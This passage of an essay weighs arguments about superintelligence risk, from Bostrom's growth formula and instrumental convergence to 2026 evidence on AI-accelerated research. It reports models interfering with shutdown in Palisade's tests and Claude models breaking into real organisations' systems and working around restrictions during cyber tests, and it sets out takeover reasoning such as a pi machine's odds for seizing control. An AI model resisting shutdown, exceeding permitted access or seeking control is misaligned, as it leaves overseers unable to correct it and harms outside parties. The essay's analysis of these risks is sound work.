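If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, then R = I and the two cancel, leaving dI/dt = 1. The system becomes more intelligent, but improving it further becomes harder at the same rate, so growth is linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

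If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I, then dI/dt = I². The solution is I = 1/(1 − t), so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and I becomes infinite when t reaches 1.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 8 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential | 0.69 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Rises with intelligence | Linear | 1 | 7 | 999 |
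| Falls as 1/intelligence | Infinite in finite time | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.999 |

The choice of a year as the unit of time is arbitrary. All three systems start the same and use all their intelligence to improve themselves, but one takes a thousand times as long as another to reach the same level. So self-improvement alone doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. Bostrom noted that physical limits would stop the growth before anything became infinite.

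Bostrom did argue that AI might be easy to improve around the human level. A team missing one last insight might see its program improve enormously once it found it. The team could then buy more computers, and the program could read everything people had ever written. But the gains from reading everything and from using idle computers could come only once. All this gives reason to expect a jump, but it doesn't show that improvement would stay easy afterwards. Bostrom's case for a fast transition relied more on a huge increase in effort, first from investors' money and then from the machine's work on improving itself.

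A more basic weakness of the formula is that nobody has a unit for I. If someone measured intelligence by its logarithm instead, the exponential row of the table would become a straight line, though the machine would be the same. Nobody can measure R independently either, so whatever the growth turns out to be, one can divide the effort by it and call the result recalcitrance. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Bostrom wrote differential equations for intelligence as if it were a single quantity that could grow without limit, and that his argument depended on this simplification more than he admitted. The formula is useful for seeing what people disagree about, but not for predicting how fast machine intelligence will grow.

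### The objections

The philosopher John Searle denied that computers have any intelligence of their own. Reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014, he argued that a computer manipulates symbols by rules without understanding what they mean. In his view, Deep Blue didn't know it was playing chess, and a machine without beliefs or desires could hardly decide to get rid of us. Searle had defended this position since 1980 with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to answer Chinese questions so well that people outside think he understands them.

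Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already allowed for Searle's objection, because it concerns performance and he expressly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. The man in Searle's room still gives the right answers. On Searle's view, AlphaGo understood what it was doing no more than Deep Blue did, but it still beat Lee Sedol. Searle may well have been right about understanding, but his argument can't show that there is anything a computer will be unable to do.

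The engineer Rodney Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat* (November 2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people had confused real progress in one part of AI, mainly recognising patterns, with progress towards a machine with intentions. Stuart Russell, writing on Edge that month, worried instead that machines without consciousness or malice could make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective.

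Brooks was right about the systems of 2014, none of which could pursue a goal for a few hours. His estimate of "a few hundred years" was a much bolder claim, and he had no better method for reaching it than the people he criticised had for their dates. Programs can now work towards a goal for hours, though they are still tools in the sense that people give them the goal.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (April 2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, and pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, but neither can be placed above or below people on a single scale of intelligence.

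This is a good objection to the I in Bostrom's formula but a poor one to superintelligence, which he defined as outdoing people in virtually all domains of interest. A decathlete who runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than a rival is the better athlete, even though nobody can add seconds to metres. Kelly's essay makes a stronger point against "thinkism", his name for the belief that enough thinking will solve any problem. To learn how a drug affects people over ten years, somebody has to give it to them and wait. A superintelligence would also need to run experiments, which take time.

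François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, took this further in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017). He argued that a mind is intelligent only in relation to a body, an environment and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus would probably be of little use to the octopus. People with an IQ of 170 don't usually achieve vastly more than people with an IQ of 130, because their circumstances limit them. Most of what we call human intelligence is stored outside our heads, in language, books and tools that took a civilisation to build. Science, he added, is already a self-improving system, because its discoveries produce better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. He argued that its progress has nevertheless been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

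In Bostrom's terms, Chollet was saying that recalcitrance rises as fast as effort.

Yudkowsky replied in December. He agreed that no mind is good at every conceivable problem, but argued that our world has a great deal of regularity, which some minds exploit much better than others. Human brains evolved on the savanna but still worked on the Moon, while chimpanzees, which had much the same environment as our ancestors, never built a rocket. This is a strong answer to the claim that circumstances set the limit, since a modest change in the brain made such a large difference. It is a weaker answer to the argument from science. People on Yudkowsky's side usually say that all of those scientists had the same kind of brain, so science has never had the most important part of the feedback loop, in which the researchers themselves get better. They are right that this part is missing, but nobody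 could find out in 2017 whether adding it would overcome the growing difficulty of research, because no machines were doing research.

### AI research in 2026

Machines now do a good deal of the work of designing AI, the activity in the second step of Good's argument. AI companies use agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, to write code, run experiments and look for faults. Several groups have tried to measure this work.

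METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve for each AI that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. In the original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

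These figures are rougher than they look. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The rapid trend is therefore more secure than any particular horizon. But the trend has no natural scale, which is the same problem as with Bostrom's I. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

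Performance on real work is lower. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' work. The November instalment (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

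A model can manage 27-hour tasks in one study and fail half the time at three-hour tasks in another. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, whereas office work often has neither. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that projections from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI's own work and 41 times too long for Google's. The companies' figures are more relevant to how much AI speeds up research, and they are also rising quickly.

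The most direct evidence comes from internal data that Anthropic let METR examine, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the modern name for Good's process. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The finding surprised some well-informed people. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

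Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. Other data provide some support. Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that if the code is as good and concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output.

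Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a doubling in the rate of progress to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. If each had contributed half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

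But researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Tripling output with the same computers therefore takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when everyone works faster, so even more labour is needed. Cotra guesses about ten times, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, but people judge their own productivity poorly.

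These figures can at last be put into Bostrom's formula, and they support both sides. Effort has increased enormously, as Bostrom said it would. But a roughly tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the speed, so the resistance that Kelly and Chollet described is also real, though it has slowed the feedback loop rather than stopped it.

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't yet tell from the data whether it will. One doubling in speed fits the exponential row of the table and the row where recalcitrance falls, but it also fits a single step up to a faster, steady pace. Progress in public models looks roughly like such a step. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best models gained 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September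 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models, and that the pace has been steady since then. The evidence suggesting a further acceleration comes from Anthropic's unreleased models, and there are only a few of them.

None of this settles how long Bostrom's transition would take either, because he measures it from when machines reach the human level in general, and they haven't. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and nobody has an automatic check for whether a research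 idea is worth a year's work. If that kind of judgement stays difficult for models, people will still have to make these decisions, and the speed of research will depend on them. If models learn it as they learned coding, the main remaining limit will be the number of chips available for experiments.

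## Whether a very capable machine would act against people

Machines that overtook people, however quickly, would endanger people only if they did something harmful. In their 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors gave no reason to expect that, but Nick Bostrom gave one in *Superintelligence*. He argued that great intelligence doesn't guarantee decent goals, and that a machine could do terrible damage while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless.

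### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning whatever a system pursues for its own sake. Having a goal needn't involve feelings. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in the sense that it picks the moves most likely to lead there. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same program will search just as deeply for ways to lose.

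The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Some are more likely than others, since companies will at least try to build machines with useful goals. But if the thesis is true, nobody can count on a machine becoming kind merely by becoming more intelligent. Some philosophers disagree, because they think a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. They may be right, but it would be rash to rely on it.

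Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. A woman who wants to open a bakery and a woman who wants to cure malaria both need money, and both need to stay alive long enough to succeed. Similarly, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and become more capable.

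MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, from November 2014, uses the example of a machine built to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The machine would have a reason to acquire more computers, since they would let it calculate more digits. It would also have a reason to resist being reprogrammed to count grains of sand, since it would then calculate fewer digits. People would be a hazard to it because they might turn it off or build a rival.

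MIRI concluded that a superhuman AI would have good reason to take over the world whatever its goal, with few exceptions. The strength of that reason depends on the goal and the chance of success. Suppose a machine whose goal is to calculate digits will calculate 100 billion if it behaves, 1,000 billion if it seizes control, and none if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%. If control would bring a million billion digits, one chance in 10,000 is enough. If the machine needs only the first 100 billion digits, it has much less to gain by trying. So the conclusion holds for a very powerful machine with an open-ended goal, but a weak machine may do better by cooperating. Bostrom worried that a weak machine might cooperate only until it was strong enough to stop, a change he called a treacherous turn.

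### The paperclip example

In 2003, Bostrom illustrated the danger with an imaginary machine whose owners want it to make as many paperclips as possible. It uses up its steel, finds more, and designs better factories than any person could. As Shermer (2017) recounts in *Apocalypse A.I*, it eventually turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. People would be an obstacle because they occupy land, use electricity and might switch the machine off, although their bodies, with about four grams of iron each, would be a poor source of steel.

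The paperclip example shows that a machine can kill people without hating them. It also shows that a machine with a pointless goal can still be intelligent, since the paperclip machine has to understand metallurgy, finance and human behaviour extremely well.

Bostrom's story doesn't show that anyone will build a machine with a single open-ended goal, or that nobody would notice such a machine buying up steelworks. Bostrom assumes that the machine is powerful enough to achieve its goal. The story therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, though people on both sides often treated it as a forecast.

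### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell did without the paperclips. In "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short comment on the website Edge in November 2014, he made an argument that surveys later put to other AI researchers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers give a system a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system chooses the actions with the highest expected score.
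2. The rule may leave out things people care about, because human values are very hard to pin down.
3. When the score depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values.
4. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad for them, even though the system has done exactly what its rule rewards.
5. A sufficiently capable system will also protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it to complete its task.

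A hypothetical machine runs a dam and divides 100 units of water between a farm and the river below. Its owners score it only on the farm's harvest. The harvest in tonnes is ten times the square root of the number of units the farm receives.

| Water for the farm | Water for the river | Harvest in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 71 |
| 70 | 30 | 84 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

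The river is the omitted variable. The machine drains it because the hundredth unit of water still adds half a tonne to the harvest. The owners might gladly have accepted a harvest of 71 tonnes to keep half the water in the river, but the score doesn't include that preference. A less capable machine, with leaky canals that could carry only 60 units to the farm, would have left the river flowing.

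The machine harms the river because the farm can use its water. The score also leaves out the colour of the pump house, but repainting it wouldn't help the harvest, so Russell was right to write "often" and not "always". The owners can add a rule that the river must receive 30 units, which reduces the harvest by 16 tonnes. The machine may then pump water from beneath the village wells, which the owners also forgot to include in the score.

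The owners could instead ask for less. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's claim holds when a system only has to bring its variables to plausible values. If the owners want only 71 tonnes, the machine can stop after using 50 units of water. But if they score it on its chance of reaching 71 tonnes, it has a reason to hoard the remaining water in case of drought. Bostrom similarly argued that a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips might keep building equipment to check its count.

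Russell noted that AI research ordinarily aimed to improve decision-making, whatever the utility function, and that companies and governments were spending billions a year on it. The danger he described would therefore come from the field's success. He wanted researchers to aim instead for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", which is hard because people disagree about their values and nobody can define them mathematically.

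### The Edge exchange

Russell was contributing to a discussion that Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, had started. Lanier had talked for an hour with Edge's editor, John Brockman, about the warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Brockman published the talk as *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) and invited comments of up to 500 words. Eighteen people contributed, including Rodney Brooks, Kevin Kelly, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine.

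Lanier thought technologists had rebuilt an old religion, with a coming superintelligence in place of a god. He complained that the story distracted people from the human work the machines relied on. Translation programs, for example, depended on sentences taken every day from millions of translators, who weren't paid for them. He may have been right about that, but the danger doesn't depend on who deserves credit for a machine's abilities.

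He imagined cheap 3D-printed drones that could kill people, and thought it would make no difference whether terrorists or an AI sent them out. He concluded that society should worry about the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world. MIRI replied that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their hands rather than their intelligence.

Controlling the drones would help in both of Lanier's cases. But his approach works only if people know in advance which equipment is dangerous, and Russell's examples were billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, already connected to the internet. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker later argued that a hostile AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without people's cooperation. But people do cooperate with computers, and in 2026 companies routinely give AI agents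 access to their email, code and customer records.

Brooks had argued that week, in an essay that appeared on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), that a malevolent AI would need both an intention to do harm and a deep understanding of people. He said the Roomba, made by his previous company, was perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world, and pointed out that it doesn't know humans exist. Treating a person like any other obstacle is harmless in a vacuum cleaner, but a machine that ran a power grid and took no account of people would be close to what Russell feared. Brooks was right that a machine would have to understand people to outwit them, but it wouldn't have to wish them ill.

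Kelly called the risk of a machine acting against people an engineering problem. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, he wrote that no AI, as far as he could tell, had yet made a decision its creators regretted, and that if one did, they would change the program. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gives an example to the contrary. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. The software efficiently did something its programmers hadn't intended. Kelly could fairly reply that the damage ended in less than an hour and was not a global catastrophe.

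Kelly also saw no advantage to an AI in preventing people from reprogramming it, and thought it might just as easily let anyone do so. The pi machine example shows why this is unlikely for a system with a fixed goal, unless it expects the people making the change to serve that goal better than it can. Kelly partly conceded the point when he observed that evolution had made human minds hard to reprogram and that AIs might need the same protection.

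### Whether ambition comes from evolution

Pinker asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. Intelligence, he wrote, is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributed human despots to natural selection, which gave humans a taste for dominance. He thought AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

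Shermer made much the same argument the next year in an Edge essay, *When It Comes To AI, Think Protopia, Not Utopia Or Dystopia* (Shermer, 2015). He wrote that evolution gave people hunger, jealousy and a desire for revenge as shortcuts, so that they didn't have to calculate the calories in a meal or the harm done by an injustice. Because nobody had built such emotions into computers, he concluded that it would never occur to a computer to turn on people.

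MIRI welcomed Pinker's premise, which is the orthogonality thesis, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. The pi machine has no hormones or desire to dominate, but it still has a reason to take people's computers. MIRI compared such a machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them or even having evolved to attack them, just by being good at taking the resources they both use.

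So the evolutionary objection applies to the robots of Hollywood films but not to the argument that Russell and Bostrom made. It still has some merit. Every animal has ancestors that survived and reproduced, so we're used to minds that care about their own future, but a machine needn't have any lasting goal. AlphaGo played Go better than anyone alive, but it never tried to acquire more processors, because it could only place a stone, pass or resign. Instrumental convergence applies to systems that can plan actions in the wider world and keep pursuing an aim when something gets in the way. Engineers could avoid building such systems, but they have a strong commercial reason to build them, since customers want an assistant that deals with obstacles.

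In his 2017 column, Shermer added several objections, including one from the roboticist Alan Winfield, who had listed five things that would all have to happen before AI became a threat: people build a human-level AI, it comes to understand how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to pull the plug. If these steps were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. The number of steps is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. The steps are also connected, since on Russell's account a superintelligent system would be likely to consume resources and try to stop people from unplugging it.

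Shermer took comfort from DeepMind's work on a "big red button" to stop an AI, but the researchers studied the button partly because a program that learns from rewards might learn to disable it. He also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who thought that any AI with wants would be open to rewards and punishments from us. That is true as long as people remain strong enough to punish it, which is the point in dispute. When Shermer made a similar case in *Skeptic*, Torres (2017) called it "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. This was too harsh on Shermer's point that slow progress would give people time to add checks at each stage, which is a real objection, though it depends on the speed of the transition.

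### Whether an intelligent machine would know what we meant

It seems odd that a machine could outwit the whole human race but not realise that its owners wanted only a reasonable number of paperclips. Pinker made this objection forcefully in 2019, calling the paperclip scenario self-refuting. He argued that it requires people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains yet makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". To Pinker, interpreting what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers could hardly leave them out by accident.

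Bostrom had answered the point about misunderstanding in 2014. He argued that the machine may understand what its programmers meant, but its final goal is the one they actually gave it. Their intentions will matter to it only as far as they help it achieve that goal. Similarly, a tax lawyer can understand what Parliament meant by a law and use that understanding to find a loophole.

Pinker's two objections are hard to reconcile. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, as he wrote in 2014, then understanding what people want doesn't give a machine the goal of providing it. But if understanding does give a machine the right goals, then goals can come from intelligence, which contradicts his 2014 claim.

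His argument is stronger if a company can build a system whose goal is to do what its users mean, because a more intelligent system would then be better at it. The advocates of 2014 mostly pictured a goal as a formula that somebody had to write out in full. Today's language models take requests in ordinary English and usually fill in the unspoken parts sensibly. If someone asks for help with a paperclip business, the model will write a business plan. The literal-minded genie now looks like a poor guide to how such systems fail. But companies shape these models by rewarding some answers and actions over others, and that process can leave things out, as the dam's owners did.

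A separate argument, that engineers would make such machines safe, partly answers the case for danger. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) had already called it "bizarre" to think that roboticists wouldn't build in safeguards. He expected them to use the common sense that goes into table saws and space heaters, and to have plenty of time for feedback. Testing does find many faults. Bostrom's answer was the treacherous turn, in which a machine that understood it was being tested, as a table saw cannot, might behave well until it no longer had to. But this assumes a machine with a stable goal that it can hide for as long as necessary, and in 2014 there was no evidence either way about whether training would produce one.

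### AI behaviour in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now look for some of this behaviour, because AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When asked to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

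Resisting shutdown looks like instrumental convergence, since a program can't finish its problems once it is off. But the instructions were ambiguous about whether the problems or the shutdown mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when they made it clear that the shutdown took priority. Palisade later found other models that sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. The experiments show that models can put a task ahead of a shutdown, but not that they value their own survival.

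Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case a model put a malicious package in a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

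In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour in four cases misaligned. The models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems involved were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. British government testers reported another case, which is not among the four.

These cases resemble the dam more than the paperclip factory. The testers wanted the models to break into computers, so the break-ins are no sign of a secret ambition. But the models neglected whose computers they were breaking into. A person who had been told that everything was simulated might have made the same mistake at first, but ought to have stopped as evidence mounted that the computers were real. Pinker expected the ability to interpret such evidence to keep a machine from blundering, but the models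 had that ability and didn't stop.

Later events also cast doubt on Kelly's confidence in engineers' common sense. Several leading AI companies let models trained to break into computers reach real ones. In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which is roughly the response Kelly predicted.

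The best news in the assessment is that it found no concealment. The machine Bostrom considered most dangerous hides its intentions, and a company that can see what its models did can change how it trains them. But Anthropic was investigating its own products, and four cases are too few to show that models never hide what they are doing. The cases do show that a model can cause harm outside a test by pursuing its task too single-mindedly, as Russell had warned.

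## Whether useful work could begin decades ahead

Someone could accept Russell's argument about badly chosen goals and still see nothing useful to do about it in 2015. The machines he worried about didn't exist, and nobody knew how they would work. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known AI researchers, thought this was a good enough reason to leave the subject alone.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had taught at Stanford and helped start Google's deep-learning group before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February 2015 a reporter asked him about warnings like those from Musk and Hawking. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng explains that he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and then die of pollution there, he says, but "it's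 just not productive to work on that right now".

Ng thought the danger was hundreds or even thousands of years away, and he couldn't see how anyone would work on it. He thought human-level AI needed new ideas, and pointed to English-Chinese translation programs as evidence. The programs had been trained on far more translated text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

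Ng gave a more technical reason that September in an interview with Harris (2015), *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*. He said that almost all the money in AI came from supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that produced the ImageNet results. People learn a great deal without labels, but programs that tried to do the same were still rudimentary. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he also complained that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when the real problem was lost jobs.

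Ng described the systems of 2015 accurately, but he had little basis for his dates. In the same answer, he admitted that nobody could predict when a breakthrough in the other kinds of learning would come. In June 2018 OpenAI released the first of its GPT models, which learned mainly by predicting the next word in unlabelled books. Its successors translate far better than the programs he had in mind.

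### How early to start

Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act.

Suppose it takes thirty years of research to make a superintelligence safe. If superintelligence is eighty years away, researchers can wait fifty years before they start, but if it is twenty years away, they are already ten years late. In 2015 nobody knew how long the research would take or when superintelligence would arrive, so even a one-in-ten chance of the earlier date was a good reason for some people to begin.

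Russell also thought Ng's comparison was misleading. Companies were spending heavily to make machines more capable, while nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thought AI development was more like moving the whole human race to Mars without planning what anyone would breathe, drink or eat.

The asteroid analogy addresses only half of Ng's complaint. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path, and engineers could think of ways to deflect it. But Ng had said he didn't know how to work productively on evil AI, so a long lead time wouldn't help him. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he had explored the problem in a short paper and decided it was too remote to think about productively.

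A commenter on Slate Star Codex objected that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. Scott Alexander replied that researchers could study problems that affect many possible designs, and that nobody was proposing to write a conscience in 2015 for a machine built in 2075.

Alexander's best example was wireheading. Some patients with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate themselves, and neglect everything else. A program that learns from rewards could take control of its reward signal and stop doing the job the reward was for. This could happen to any sufficiently capable system that learns from rewards, so researchers didn't need the details of a future machine to start work on it. Alexander was still only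 about 50% confident that useful research was possible so early and that it shouldn't wait. He was over 95% confident in each earlier step of his argument, including that machines would eventually overpower us unless their goals matched ours.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell liked to tell AI researchers a story about atomic power. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read the remark in the newspaper. Irritated, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom hit by one neutron releases two, the number of neutrons can double at each step and pass 10^24 after eighty steps. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of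 Artificial Intelligence* that less than 24 hours separated Rutherford's remark from Szilard's idea.

The story is a little unfair to Rutherford. In a fuller version of the quotation, he spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal". According to the physics blog Backreaction (2011), he was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms, a hopelessly inefficient way to produce energy. The blog also cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford was well aware of what nuclear energy might lead to. Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, and Ng was right about supervised learning, but the limits of an existing method tell you very little about what someone may invent later.

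Russell's choice of story also makes breakthroughs look more common than they are. People remember Rutherford's remark because events proved it wrong so quickly. Physicists who doubted in 1955 that cheap fusion power was near were right, but AI researchers rarely hear about them.

Szilard foresaw a nuclear bomb years before anyone could build one and tried to prevent the harm, so his life offers some evidence about whether early work helps. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a 72-page study of him by MIRI researcher Katja Grace. His precautions had mixed results. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but the patent didn't keep the idea from others or interest the military. Many physicists later withheld sensitive results at his urging, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published his own.

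In 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter warning that Germany might be working on a bomb. According to Physics World, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In her study, Grace doubts that the committee Roosevelt set up in response did much to speed up the later American effort.

For most of the 1930s Szilard also didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin didn't discover that uranium atoms split until December 1938. This supports Ng, because Szilard could foresee the danger in 1933 but couldn't have designed a safe reactor. It also supports Russell, because the first bomb exploded less than seven years after the discovery.

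### The Puerto Rico meeting

Few of the people who wanted to start early were prominent AI researchers, and the Future of Life Institute needed such researchers to bring the subject into the mainstream. It held a meeting called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows nearly eighty people. They included DeepMind's three founders, the president of the AAAI, Google's general counsel, economists, law professors, Elon Musk, and researchers from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, also lists several doctoral students and a GiveWell staff member investigating global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy.

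The organisers allowed no press, and participants couldn't share what anyone had said without that person's permission. After lunch on both full days, participants had more than two hours free for the beach. The organisers had also planned the sessions carefully. The first long discussion was about jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis and others discussed how and when anyone might create human-level AI, and the organisers left questions about what such a machine would do until the afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at that afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky were on the panel. The last morning was about law and ethics, including who should be liable when a driverless car kills someone.

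Tegmark told The New Yorker that these people weren't usually in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in their drinks to prevent fistfights. Tegmark said that by the time Bostrom spoke, they were ready to listen to one another. The privacy probably helped, since a Google employee could discuss losing control of AI without the press reporting it the next day. But it also left outsiders to rely mainly on the participants' own accounts of how much anyone's views changed. People who expected to find the subject ridiculous probably didn't attend.

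### The open letter

The meeting produced an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatures on 11 January, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

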